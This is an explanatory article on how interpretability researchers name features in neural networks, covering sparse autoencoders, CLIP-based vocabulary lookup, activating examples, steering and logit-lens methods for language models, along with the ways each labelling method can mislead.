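# Naming learned features: vocabulary lookup, activating examples and scored explanations

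## Learned features and what a label says about them

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. They usually study *features*, which are single neurons, or directions in the space of the network's internal values, that they treat as units of meaning. A feature comes out of training as an unnamed row of numbers, and it needs a *label* (a word, phrase or sentence) before anyone can search for it, watch it or switch it off. Researchers label a feature by comparing its numbers with stored numbers for words, by reading the inputs on which it is most active, or by having a language model write an explanation and testing how well that explanation predicts the feature's activity. Each method fails in different ways, many of them because of what a feature is made of.

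### Why single neurons are hard to name

A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a given layer is called the *activation*. A language model has one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its text, while an image model can represent a whole picture with a single list. The list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In some layers, each entry is the output of one *neuron*, which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum.

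Some neurons can be labelled by what activates them, such as the neurons in some image models that reliably detect curves. Other neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and no short label for them can be accurate. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites an older example from the image model Inception v1, a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

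The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if each feature gets its own direction and the directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to pass five features through a two-dimensional layer. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This overlap causes interference, because activity in one feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. As long as few features are active at once, the errors stay small enough to filter out.

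Real networks have far more room than a plane. The standard measure of overlap is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the architecture fixes the axes of this space, which are the neurons, while training determines the feature directions. A single neuron can therefore easily respond to several features.

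Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues also trained models with so few active neurons that superposition could not arise, and the neurons still responded this way. They explain why with a toy calculation, in which a model has one on-off neuron and sees four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.7. They therefore stopped trying to build a model with cleaner neurons and instead decomposed the activations of an ordinary model after training.

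### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Their tool was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Let *x* be an activation. For every feature *i*, the SAE computes a single number, which is how active that feature is:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Then it rebuilds the activation from the features:

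$$\hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here *e*ᵢ is the feature's *encoder vector*, *d*ᵢ is its *decoder vector*, and *b*ᵢ and *c* are learned constants. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose *b*ᵢ is −2. If the dot product of *e*ᵢ and *x* is 5, the feature is active with strength 3 and adds 3 times *d*ᵢ to the sum. If the dot product is 1.5, the feature stays at 0 and adds nothing.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

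$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The squared error penalises bad reconstructions, and the sum penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to 0 on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The factor ‖*d*ᵢ‖ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking every *f*ᵢ and lengthening every *d*ᵢ to compensate.

The encoder vector determines when a feature is active, and the decoder vector determines what its activity adds. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating, while Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, call them keys and values. The two vectors are separate sets of numbers, and the equations don't require them to point in the same direction.

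The dictionaries are much larger than the layers they describe. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized language model of 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no neuron in the earlier layers that correlated with them above 0.3. The features were also easier to interpret than neurons. However, the SAEs rebuild the activations only approximately. They accounted for at least 65% of the variance, so the features may leave as much as a third of it unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

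### How vectors connect to words

In a language model, the *unembedding matrix* links vectors to words. It has one column for every token in the vocabulary. At the last layer, the model takes the dot product of its final activation with each column and uses the resulting scores to compute probabilities for the next token. An active feature adds a multiple of its decoder vector to the activation, so multiplying the decoder vector by the same matrix shows which tokens' scores the feature raises. As Lee and colleagues point out, how strongly the feature is active rescales these scores without reordering them, so a single ranked list of tokens serves for every input. The list covers only the feature's direct effect and omits any changes to the output that come from later layers using the feature in their own computations.

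Most image models have no vocabulary matrix to multiply a feature's direction by, but CLIP has something close to one. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Both encoders output vectors with the same number of dimensions. At each step, they compared every image in a batch of *N* image-text pairs with every text, then adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the *N* true pairs and lower that of the other combinations. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, or more than a billion combinations per step. After this training, a photograph of a dog and the phrase "a photo of a dog" should have similar vectors, so a direction that an SAE finds among the image vectors can be compared with the vectors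 of words and phrases.

### Steering

A more direct way to find out what a feature does is *steering*: setting its activation by hand while the model runs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write the change as

$$\tilde{a}_i=a_i+s\cdot a_{\max}$$

where *a*ᵢ is the feature's ordinary activation, *a*ₘₐₓ is that of the most active feature on the same input, and *s* is a factor the experimenter picks. The SAE's decoder turns the altered numbers back into an activation, and the model carries on from there. Templeton and colleagues instead clamp the feature to a multiple of its own highest recorded value. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The strength matters a good deal. With too little, nothing visible happens, and with too much the text collapses into one word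 over and over.

### Input side and output side

The label "birds" alone doesn't specify whether a feature fires on birds or makes the model talk about birds. The first describes the feature's *input side*, meaning what makes it active, and the second describes its *output side*, meaning what its activity makes the model produce.

Sometimes a label fits both the text that activates a feature and the feature's effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in their small model. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature also raised the probability of Arabic characters, and removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. However, the feature is often inactive on the Arabic prefix "al-", which activates a different feature instead.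 So when the feature is active, the text is usually Arabic, but Arabic text activates the feature much less reliably.

Other features respond to one concept in the input and promote a different one in the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business but promotes the concept of war. Someone who had read only the sentences would label it "business competition", while someone who had seen only the promoted words would label it "war", and each label would be true of one side and false of the other. The two observations are compatible because the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Both labels rest on correct observations, but a user would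 be wrong to take "war" to mean that the feature detects war and to watch it for signs that the model is reading about a battle.

A mismatch like this is not very surprising in a system that predicts the next token, since at the word "trade" the useful information is what might come after it. Arad and colleagues report an even clearer case in Gemma-2, a family of open language models from Google. A feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary", and its decoder vector, read through the unembedding matrix, also gives forms of "primary". Both suggest the same label, yet strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 shows the reverse. The tokens read from its decoder vector are all forms of "hair". None of these were among the tokens that activated it most, but moderate steering produced a coherent sentence about a girl with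 messy hair.

To see how common this is, they sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models and gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that also appear in its token list. The output score measures how much steering with the feature raises the probability of tokens in that list. Features in the first half of the layers tended to score high on input and near zero on output, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored high on both. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, which may mean that they do intermediate work. Since both scores depend on the token list, it may also mean that the list described those features poorly.

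SAE training does little to ensure that a feature's effect on the model's output matches what activates it. As Bricken and colleagues note, training uses only the activations of one layer and never the feature's effect on the output, so the match has to be tested. Templeton and colleagues tested it for a feature that was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code. They stated that this activity showed only that the feature responded to bugs, then steered the feature to see its effect. When they clamped it to three times its maximum activation, the model produced a false error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault. These results made "errors in code" a fair label for both what activates the feature and what it does.

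CLIP's image encoder produces no text, so a feature's output side has to mean what the feature adds to the image's vector and, through the vector, to the decision of any classifier that uses it.

### Too many features to label by hand

There are too many features for a person to read each one's inputs, steer it, and write a careful label covering both its inputs and its effects, which would largely solve these problems. Gur-Arieh and colleagues work with dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 features, and each dictionary covers one location in one layer. The smaller of the two Gemma-2 models that Arad and colleagues sampled has 26 layers, so using one of the smallest dictionaries for each layer gives more than 400,000 features. At a minute per feature, one person would need around 7,000 hours, or three and a half working years, and a minute is too short to steer anything. At the same rate, labeling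 the roughly one third of features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary that were ever active would take about a century. Language models can work at this scale. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, cites an early project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL.

The automatic methods use different evidence. Vocabulary lookup uses the feature's vector and needs no example inputs. With CLIP, for example, *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) searches the 20,000 most frequent English words for the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the feature's decoder vector. With a language model, one takes the tokens that the unembedding matrix ranks highest, which is evidence about the feature's effect on the output. To name a feature from top-activating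 examples, one runs a large dataset through the model, keeps the inputs on which the feature was most active, and looks for what they have in common. This gives evidence about what activates the feature but not about its later effects. A scored explanation usually starts from the same kind of examples. One language model, the explainer, writes a sentence about them, and another, the scorer, uses the sentence to predict where the feature will be active. A high score is therefore further evidence about what activates the feature, and the feature's effects remain untested.

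## Naming image features by the nearest word

For image models, Rao and colleagues introduced the version of vocabulary lookup that later studies of CLIP build on. It relies on CLIP representing images and texts in the same space, so an image direction that represents fog should point roughly the same way as the text vector for "fog".

### From a feature to a word

Rao and colleagues started from the final output of CLIP's image encoder, in a version that gives 1,024 numbers per image. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the vectors of CC3M, a collection of about three million web images, without using the captions. Then they stored CLIP's text vectors for their list of 20,000 common English words. The label of feature *i* is

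$$\ell_i=\arg\max_{v\in V}\ \cos\big(d_i,\,T(v)\big)$$

where *V* is the word list, *T*(*v*) is the text vector of word *v*, and *d*ᵢ is the feature's decoder vector. "Arg max" means the word that gives the highest similarity.

The lookup uses the decoder vector because it lies in the same space as CLIP's output. If feature *i* were the only active one, the SAE would rebuild the image's vector as a multiple of *d*ᵢ (plus the SAE's constant, if it has one). The lookup therefore finds the best one-word caption for an imaginary image containing only this feature.

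The whole procedure takes 8,192 × 20,000 comparisons, or about 164 million, which a computer can do as a single matrix multiplication. However, the formula always returns a word, even for a feature that responds to nothing recognisable, and that label looks like any other in a list. The only sign of the problem is the similarity between the feature and the chosen word, which tends to be low for such features.

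### How well the words fit

Rao and colleagues first looked at features they had chosen for their high winning similarity, such as "turquoise", "striped", "sunglasses" and "asleep". The labels fitted the top-activating images from four datasets, and the images for "asleep" showed sleeping animals of several species. Given that selection, these are the method's best cases.

For a fairer sample, the researchers ranked all the features by similarity to the nearest word and drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle and five from the bottom 2,000. They showed 22 people each feature's label with twelve of its top-activating images and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the label described it. As similarity fell, the images tended to be less consistent and the labels less accurate. Some features had consistent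 images but a poor label, and many in the bottom group had images that seemed to share no concept.

The study also included nine ordinary CLIP neurons, which scored worse, but their labels came from a different method, so the gap could reflect better features or better naming. Fifteen features out of 8,192 is a very small sample. The participants came from an internal survey and saw the proposed word while judging the images, which probably made it easier to find a fit.

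A second test used SUNAttributes, a dataset of scenes that people have annotated with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues used the attributes as the word list, dropped features whose best match was weak, and merged those that received the same label. Then they compared the attributes predicted for each image with the human annotations, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes in both sets divided by the number in either. The SAE features scored 18.3 out of 100. Using CLIP to compare each image directly with the attribute words, without the SAE, scored 22.0, and an earlier method had scored 15.7. The labelled features therefore did almost as well as CLIP alone, but neither agreed much with the annotators. The score depends on which features the SAE learned and where the experimenters set the cut-offs, as well as on how well the features were named.

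The labels were good enough to improve a classifier on the Waterbirds dataset, where the training images show land birds on land and water birds on water, but the test images also include the opposite combinations. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier that used five SAE features for each class, then sorted these ten by label into "bird" and "not bird". When they kept only the bird features, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4% overall and from 71.3% to 86.6% on land birds photographed over water. The labels included "sparrow", "gull" and "beach", but also "clic", which they counted as not a bird. Sorting birds from backgrounds is an easy test, since "sparrow" would be a useful label even for a feature that responds to any small bird.

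A feature's label also depends on which words are in the list, since a feature whose best word is missing gets a related word rather than no label. Two features labelled "bridges" responded to different kinds of bridge. When Rao and colleagues added more specific terms to the list, the labels became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". When they instead removed "bridges", the labels became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known bridge of each kind.

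One response is to accept only labels that pass a further check. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) used the same lookup and then validated the matches. They counted 140 valid concepts in a dictionary of 6,144 features, or about 2%. One was "smile", which had a similarity of 0.59 to its feature, and the images and captions that activated the feature most strongly showed or mentioned smiles. A strict check can also reject good labels, so the other 98% aren't necessarily wrong, but the lookup alone gives little reason to trust them.

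### Why the right word can lose

The nearest word can be wrong even when the right one is on the list. One reason is that images and text occupy different regions of CLIP's space. CLIP's training allows this, since a photograph only has to be closer to its own caption than to other captions.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on both the image and text vectors of CLIP and three similar models. They tested whether each feature's direction could, by itself, separate images from text. Some directions separated them perfectly, and these were generally among the most heavily used. Many others barely separated them, so they were nearly independent of the difference between images and text.

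A decoder vector can therefore mix a subject with a component that merely marks the input as an image. Write it as *d* = *s* + *m*, where *s* is the subject and *m* is the image component. For text vectors of equal length, the lookup ranks words by

$$d\cdot T(v)=s\cdot T(v)+m\cdot T(v)$$

The last term affects the ranking only if it varies from word to word, since a constant term would lower every score equally. If it varies, a word that matches the subject less well can rank first because its text vector is closer to the images.

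Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that most features are active almost exclusively on images or almost exclusively on text. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) calls this a *split dictionary* and proposes an SAE that gives images and texts with the same meaning similar sets of active features. The split is surprising because many of the directions barely distinguish images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute it to the cut-off in the encoder, which keeps only the highest-scoring features for each input. Suppose a feature needs a score of 0.50 to be active. If photographs of bicycles score 0.52 and sentences about bicycles score 0.48, the feature will be active on every photograph and none of the sentences, even though its direction fits both almost equally well.

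The lookup can still label an image feature that doesn't activate on text, because it compares directions and never checks whether the word activates the feature. But an obvious way of checking the label is lost, since someone who types "bicycle" into the text encoder and sees no activity can't conclude that "bicycle" is wrong. There also isn't always a single text feature to take the label from. Papadimitriou and colleagues linked features that were active on matching images and captions and pointed in similar directions, and they often found clusters of image features connected to clusters of text features.

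A further problem with labels for rarely used features is that the features may not reappear when the SAE is retrained, so even an accurate label may not apply to the next SAE. Retraining an SAE from a different random start produced a dictionary whose average match with the original was only 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. For the 512 most heavily used features, the match was 0.92.

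Words are also ambiguous. CLIP gives "crane" one text vector, although the word can mean a bird or a machine, so two different features could both receive it. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) studied how such ambiguity affects classification. They looked for images that CLIP confidently matched to the wrong ImageNet class name, and flagged features that contributed far more to the match than they did for true members of the class. They inspected these features and found more than 220 failure cases, which involved words with several meanings, compounds such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, or objects that often appear together. Putting the word into a phrase such as "an image of…" helped more with writing in the image than with double meanings. They tested CLIP's predictions rather than feature labels, but a vocabulary lookup uses the same text vectors and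 so has the same ambiguity.

### Hugo Fry's failed lookup

Hugo Fry trained an SAE on CLIP independently of Rao and colleagues at about the same time, but had much less success naming the features. Fry mapped each feature's encoder vector into the space shared by CLIP's images and texts. He then embedded the sentence "A photo of a …" for each ImageNet class name, computed the cosine similarities and converted them into probabilities. The most probable class names did not explain the features. Fry recalled that the decoder vectors gave no good labels either, even when shifted by the decoder's constant vector.

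Fry spent less than a day on this and did not describe the wrong labels, so the result is weak evidence against lookup in general. The word list may partly explain the result, since Fry's features included Italy, the First World War and pixelation, while ImageNet's thousand classes are mostly kinds of object, 118 of them dogs. But there were also features for mushrooms and border terriers, which are both ImageNet classes, so missing words can't be the full explanation.

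Where in the model the features come from probably matters too. Rao and colleagues took theirs from CLIP's final output, where image vectors can be compared directly with text. Fry's came from inside the image encoder and still had to pass through its remaining steps. Dreyer and colleagues point out that projecting a single feature onto text treats it as the only thing in the activation. In an image, many features are active together, and CLIP rescales their sum before producing its output, so the effect of one feature depends on the others.

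They tested how much this matters by switching features off in order of their estimated importance to a class. Ranking features only by similarity to the class name worked less well than also considering each feature's activation and its effect on the particular image. So even a correctly labelled feature may contribute little to a given prediction of that label.

### Using activations to choose the word

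CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng introduced in 2023, avoids comparing the feature's vector with text at all. It compares two patterns of activity over a set of images, as Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, explain. For image *i* and word *k*, CLIP computes a score

$$P_{ik}=I(x_i)\cdot T(v_k)$$

where *I*(*xᵢ*) is the image's vector. Each word now has a column of scores, one for every image. The neuron or feature to be named has a column of its own, *q*, which contains its activations on the same images. The label is the word whose column is most similar to *q*:

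$$\ell=\arg\max_k\ \mathrm{sim}(P_{:,k},\,q)$$

If a neuron activates on images 3, 8 and 20, for example, and CLIP scores those same images highest for "striped", then "striped" is a strong candidate for the neuron's name. The similarity function is a form of *pointwise mutual information*, which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. This version gives extra weight to the images that activate the neuron most.

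The neuron can belong to any image model, since CLIP is only used to score the images. The distance between images and text should also affect this method less. If that distance adds the same amount to a word's score on every image, the same images still score highest for the word. But CLIP-Dissect can find only concepts that appear in the chosen images, and two concepts that always appear together will have nearly the same column of scores.

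This method also depends on CLIP's judgement, as Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge. They measure how interpretable an SAE is by averaging the nearest word's similarity score over all features. For the same SAE, this average ranged from 0.154 to 0.220 depending on which CLIP-like model scored the images. A good match is also weak evidence of how a feature affects the model's output. Of the 65,536 features in an SAE for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, only 19% were above average both in this similarity and in how well steering with them worked. Another 20% matched a word well but worked poorly for steering.

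Dreyer and colleagues use a simpler method of the same kind. They average the CLIP vectors of a feature's top-activating images and choose the label nearest to that average. The label's score is its similarity to the average minus an empty text prompt's similarity to it. The subtraction is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen, but it makes the score's sign informative. A negative score means that an empty prompt fits the images better than the label does, which is a good reason to reject the label.

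Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, changed the model instead. They trained a new version of CLIP whose output has 55,296 entries rather than 768 and passes through a ReLU. In the version whose features they examined, about 0.5% of the entries are active at a time, so each entry can serve as a feature without a separate SAE. Since the image and text encoders share these entries, a word can activate a feature directly. The label is then simply the word that activates it most:

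$$\ell_i=\arg\max_{v\in V}\ f_i\big(T(v)\big)$$

They built a list of 98,619 words for this by combining the first word of every synonym set in WordNet, a large dictionary database, with the 20,000 common words that Rao and colleagues used.

Naming a feature by its top word would not work if the feature were active only on images, but most features in Sparse CLIP respond to both images and text, and already did after 1% of training. Qin and colleagues compared each feature's top words with its top images from a sample of 80,000 and found that they usually agreed. They did not measure how often the single top word was right. For example, the images for a "British" feature show currency, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly names of cities, so the top word alone would have named the feature after one town. Another feature is active on both dog roses and rose hips, and probably no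 single word on the list covers both.

The new model classified images about as well as an ordinary CLIP that Qin and colleagues trained for comparison, though it was worse at matching images to captions. Its labels apply only to its own features, so someone who wants to understand an existing CLIP model still has to name that model's features.

### Adding the parent's vector back

The way an SAE is organised can also make the vectors of its specific features misleading. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) use a *Matryoshka SAE*, named after the Russian nesting dolls, with 8,192 features in six groups. Training requires the first group, of about 65 features, to rebuild the activation as well as it can alone, then the first two groups together, and so on. The early features learn general concepts, and the later ones learn the remaining details.

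As a result, the decoder vector of a late feature represents only part of a concept. If a general feature already supplies "potato", a feature for baked potatoes only has to supply the difference between baked potatoes and potatoes in general. That difference may not resemble any word. In Wittenmayer and colleagues' illustration, plain lookup labels such a feature "Inspiron", a line of Dell laptops. They report that plain lookup works well for the first group of features but fails for later groups.

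To fix this, they add the vectors of the more general features, or *parents*, before looking for a word. To find the parents, they divide each image into 196 patches and record which features are active in each. Feature *a* is a parent of feature *j* if at least 75% of *j*'s total activation falls on patches where *a* is also active. Suppose *j* is active on three patches with strengths 5, 3 and 2, and *a* is active on the first two. The share is 8 out of 10, or 80%, so *a* is a parent. Using patches helps to exclude features that only happen to occur together, since a cow and a field often appear in the same image but much less often in the same patch.

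The vector that they compare with the word list is

$$v_j=c+1.33\Big(w_{jj}\,d_j+\sum_{a}p_{aj}\,w_{aj}\,d_a\Big)$$

The sum runs over the parents of *j*, *p*ₐⱼ is the share just described, and *w*ₐⱼ is the average activation of *a* on the 30 patches where *j* is most active. The SAE's constant vector is *c*, and the factor 1.33, chosen by experiment, strengthens the features relative to it. The result resembles the activation of a typical patch that contains the concept, which is closer to what CLIP was trained to compare with text.

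A two-dimensional example shows why this helps. Let the first axis stand for turtles and the second for a leathery texture. A parent feature for turtles has the decoder vector (1, 0), and its child, which is active on leatherback turtles, has (0, 0.6). The list contains "leather" at (0, 1) and "leatherback turtle" at (0.8, 0.6). The child's cosine similarity is 1 with "leather" and 0.6 with "leatherback turtle", so plain lookup picks "leather". Now add 0.8 times the parent:

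$$(0,\,0.6)+0.8\times(1,\,0)=(0.8,\,0.6)$$

The similarity with "leather" falls to 0.6 and the similarity with "leatherback turtle" rises to 1, so the lookup picks the right label. (The example leaves out *c*, and without *c* the factor 1.33 changes only the vector's length.)

The label also depends on how much weight the parent is given. In this example, "leather" is still the nearest word if the parent's weight is below 0.3. If the list also contains "turtle" at (1, 0), that word becomes the nearest once the weight exceeds 1.8. Too much weight on the parent therefore gives a label that is true but too general. Wittenmayer and colleagues show a group of features under "sun lounger" in which several children have overly general labels, although they suggest that the cause may be a missing word or CLIP's limited ability to make fine distinctions.

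The repair also depends on pairing each feature with the right parent. Wittenmayer and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the top images for 1,000 pairs of parent and child features. It found a recognisable concept in both features for 727 of the pairs, and a clear parent and child in 376 of those. In 300 of the 376, or 80%, its choice of parent matched the method's. In the other 20%, the method may be adding a specific concept to a general one.

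They also improved the word list by adding multi-word expressions and common terms from web captions, and by removing words too abstract to picture. They put each entry into ten short phrases for each of three parts of speech, such as "a photo of someone …" for a verb, and the lookup uses whichever part of speech fits best. A feature can therefore be called "smiling" as easily as "smile".

### Comparing the labels with human ones

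To test the labels, Wittenmayer and colleagues paid annotators to name 908 features in one or two words. The annotators saw each feature's five top-activating images, with the active regions marked, but not its automatic label. This is a better design than asking people whether a suggested word fits. The researchers then measured the similarity between the human and automatic labels using SentenceBERT, a model that turns phrases into vectors. The automatic labels were closer to the human ones than labels drawn at random from the same set (*p* < 10⁻¹⁵).

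That rules out chance, but it's a weak test, because with hundreds of features even a modest advantage over random labels will give a tiny *p*-value. The study also didn't include labels from plain lookup, so its results don't show how much adding the parents helped.

A second test compared CFM with earlier methods. For each image in a standard collection, GPT-5-mini judged whether the labels of the ten most active features described something in the picture. Some word lists are more likely than others to be right by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score that ten random labels from the same method received. CFM's labels scored 42.8 percentage points above random ones, compared with 26.2 points for the SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues and 20.4 for that of Rao and colleagues. The three methods also differ in their SAEs and word lists, and only CFM works patch by patch, so the parents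 may account for only part of the gain. The test can also pass a wrong label, such as "plate" for a feature that responds to forks, if there is a plate in the picture.

Steering gives a stricter test, because switching off a feature labelled "cat" should remove the cat from a caption. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained a captioning model on CFM's features and used another language model to select which features to switch off from their labels. This removed cats from 78% of the captions that had mentioned them, compared with 19% for steering along CLIP's text vector for "cat". For forks, the rates were 24% with the labelled features and 62% with the text vector. Over all the images, the labelled features did better by five percentage points. A failure doesn't always mean the label is wrong, since other features may carry the same information.

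Wittenmayer and colleagues find several kinds of wrong label in a random sample. Some are near misses, such as "accessory fruit" and "baking dish", and others name something that tends to appear alongside the concept. Features for shapes and textures are especially difficult because the lookup tends to give them the name of a similar-looking object, such as "pigs knuckles".

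## Naming language-model features by the tokens they promote

In a language model, vocabulary lookup needs no second model or separate word list, because the unembedding matrix already has a column for every token. The idea goes back to 2020, when a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, applied the matrix to GPT-2's intermediate activations to see which token the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. The method is called the *logit lens*, after *logits*, the scores a model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. Geva and colleagues (2022) extended it to vectors in a model's weights, and Bloom and Lin (2024) used it on SAE features.

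### From a decoder vector to a list of tokens

Let *U* be the unembedding matrix and *d* a feature's decoder vector. The logit lens gives every token a score:

$$s=U^{\top}d$$

The feature directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their version *VocabProj*, short for vocabulary projection. It includes the normalisation that the model applies just before the unembedding matrix:

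$$s=U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

LayerNorm brings a vector to a standard size and then multiplies each dimension by a learned amount. This can change the ranking of the tokens because some dimensions then count for more. When the model runs, LayerNorm acts on the whole activation, to which many features contribute, so applying it to a single decoder vector is an approximation.

To turn the scores into a label, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens to GPT-4o mini, which wrote a description. This step can introduce its own error because they didn't distinguish between concepts that a feature promotes and those it suppresses. A feature that makes the model avoid French words could get a label about French, and someone who amplified it to get more French would get less.

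### TokenChange

VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication and never runs the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried a method that does run it, called *TokenChange*. They took 32 random passages of 32 tokens each from the Pile, a large text collection, and recorded the score of every vocabulary token at every position. Then they clamped the feature to a high value *m*, ran the passages again and averaged the changes:

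$$\Delta_v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y_{n,v}^{(m)}-y_{n,v}\big)$$

Here *y*ₙ,ᵥ is the ordinary score of token *v* at position *n*, the superscript marks the score with the feature clamped, and *N* is the number of positions. The explainer receives the 20 tokens at each end of the list.

TokenChange includes everything that later layers do with the feature, since those layers run while the experimenter clamps it. But its results depend on *m*, because a feature may promote one set of tokens at ordinary strength and another at ten times that strength, and the method provides no single correct setting. Both methods usually describe a feature's effects better than labels from activating examples do, but they describe its inputs less well.

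Neither method requires text on which the feature is active, so both can label features that look dead. In some SAEs for Gemma-2, up to 29% of features had no recorded activating input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 such features and used the tokens and descriptions from both methods to build 1,600 prompts for each feature. At least one prompt activated 62% of the features from SAEs trained on the model's main activations, but only 9% of those from SAEs trained on the output of the neuron blocks inside its layers. In most successful cases, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some of these successes may be luck, but the token lists often led to inputs that a dataset search had missed.

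### Why features in early layers give fragments

The logit lens works best in layers near the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj's labels described a feature's effects poorly in early layers and gradually better in later ones. The token list of an early feature often contains word fragments with nothing obvious in common, and an explainer asked to find a theme may invent one.

The logit lens measures only a feature's *direct effect* on the logits. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a decoder vector added at layer 3 is still part of the sum after the final layer. But the vector also changes the output of every later layer, and those changes are added to the sum too. These *indirect effects* can be much larger than the direct effect, especially when many layers remain.

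Take a two-dimensional model with two tokens, "dog" at (1, 0) and "leash" at (0, 1), and a feature with the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). The direct scores are

$$\text{dog}: 0.6\qquad \text{leash}: 0.8$$

so the logit lens labels the feature "leash". Now suppose that a later layer swaps the two coordinates. Since a layer can only add to what it receives, it does this by adding (0.2, −0.2):

$$(0.6,\,0.8)+(0.2,\,-0.2)=(0.8,\,0.6)$$

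The final score is 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "leash", so the feature mainly promotes "dog". TokenChange would find this, because raising the feature's activation from 0 to 10 adds 8 to the score of "dog" and 6 to that of "leash". The logit lens would still give "leash", and its list would not show that this is a mistake.

### Carrying the vector through the remaining layers

One remedy is the *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. It multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector before applying the unembedding matrix. Training fits a separate matrix and vector for each layer so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final prediction.

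The tuned lens works well for whole activations but helps little with single features. Lee and colleagues used tuned lenses for several models. From whole activations, the tuned lenses' predictions were 42% to 79% closer to the models' final predictions than the logit lens's were, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. For individual decoder vectors, the tuned lenses' token lists were no better overall than the logit lens's. Lee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens generalises badly to single features because it learns from dense mixtures of many features, which differ from a single decoder vector in size and structure.

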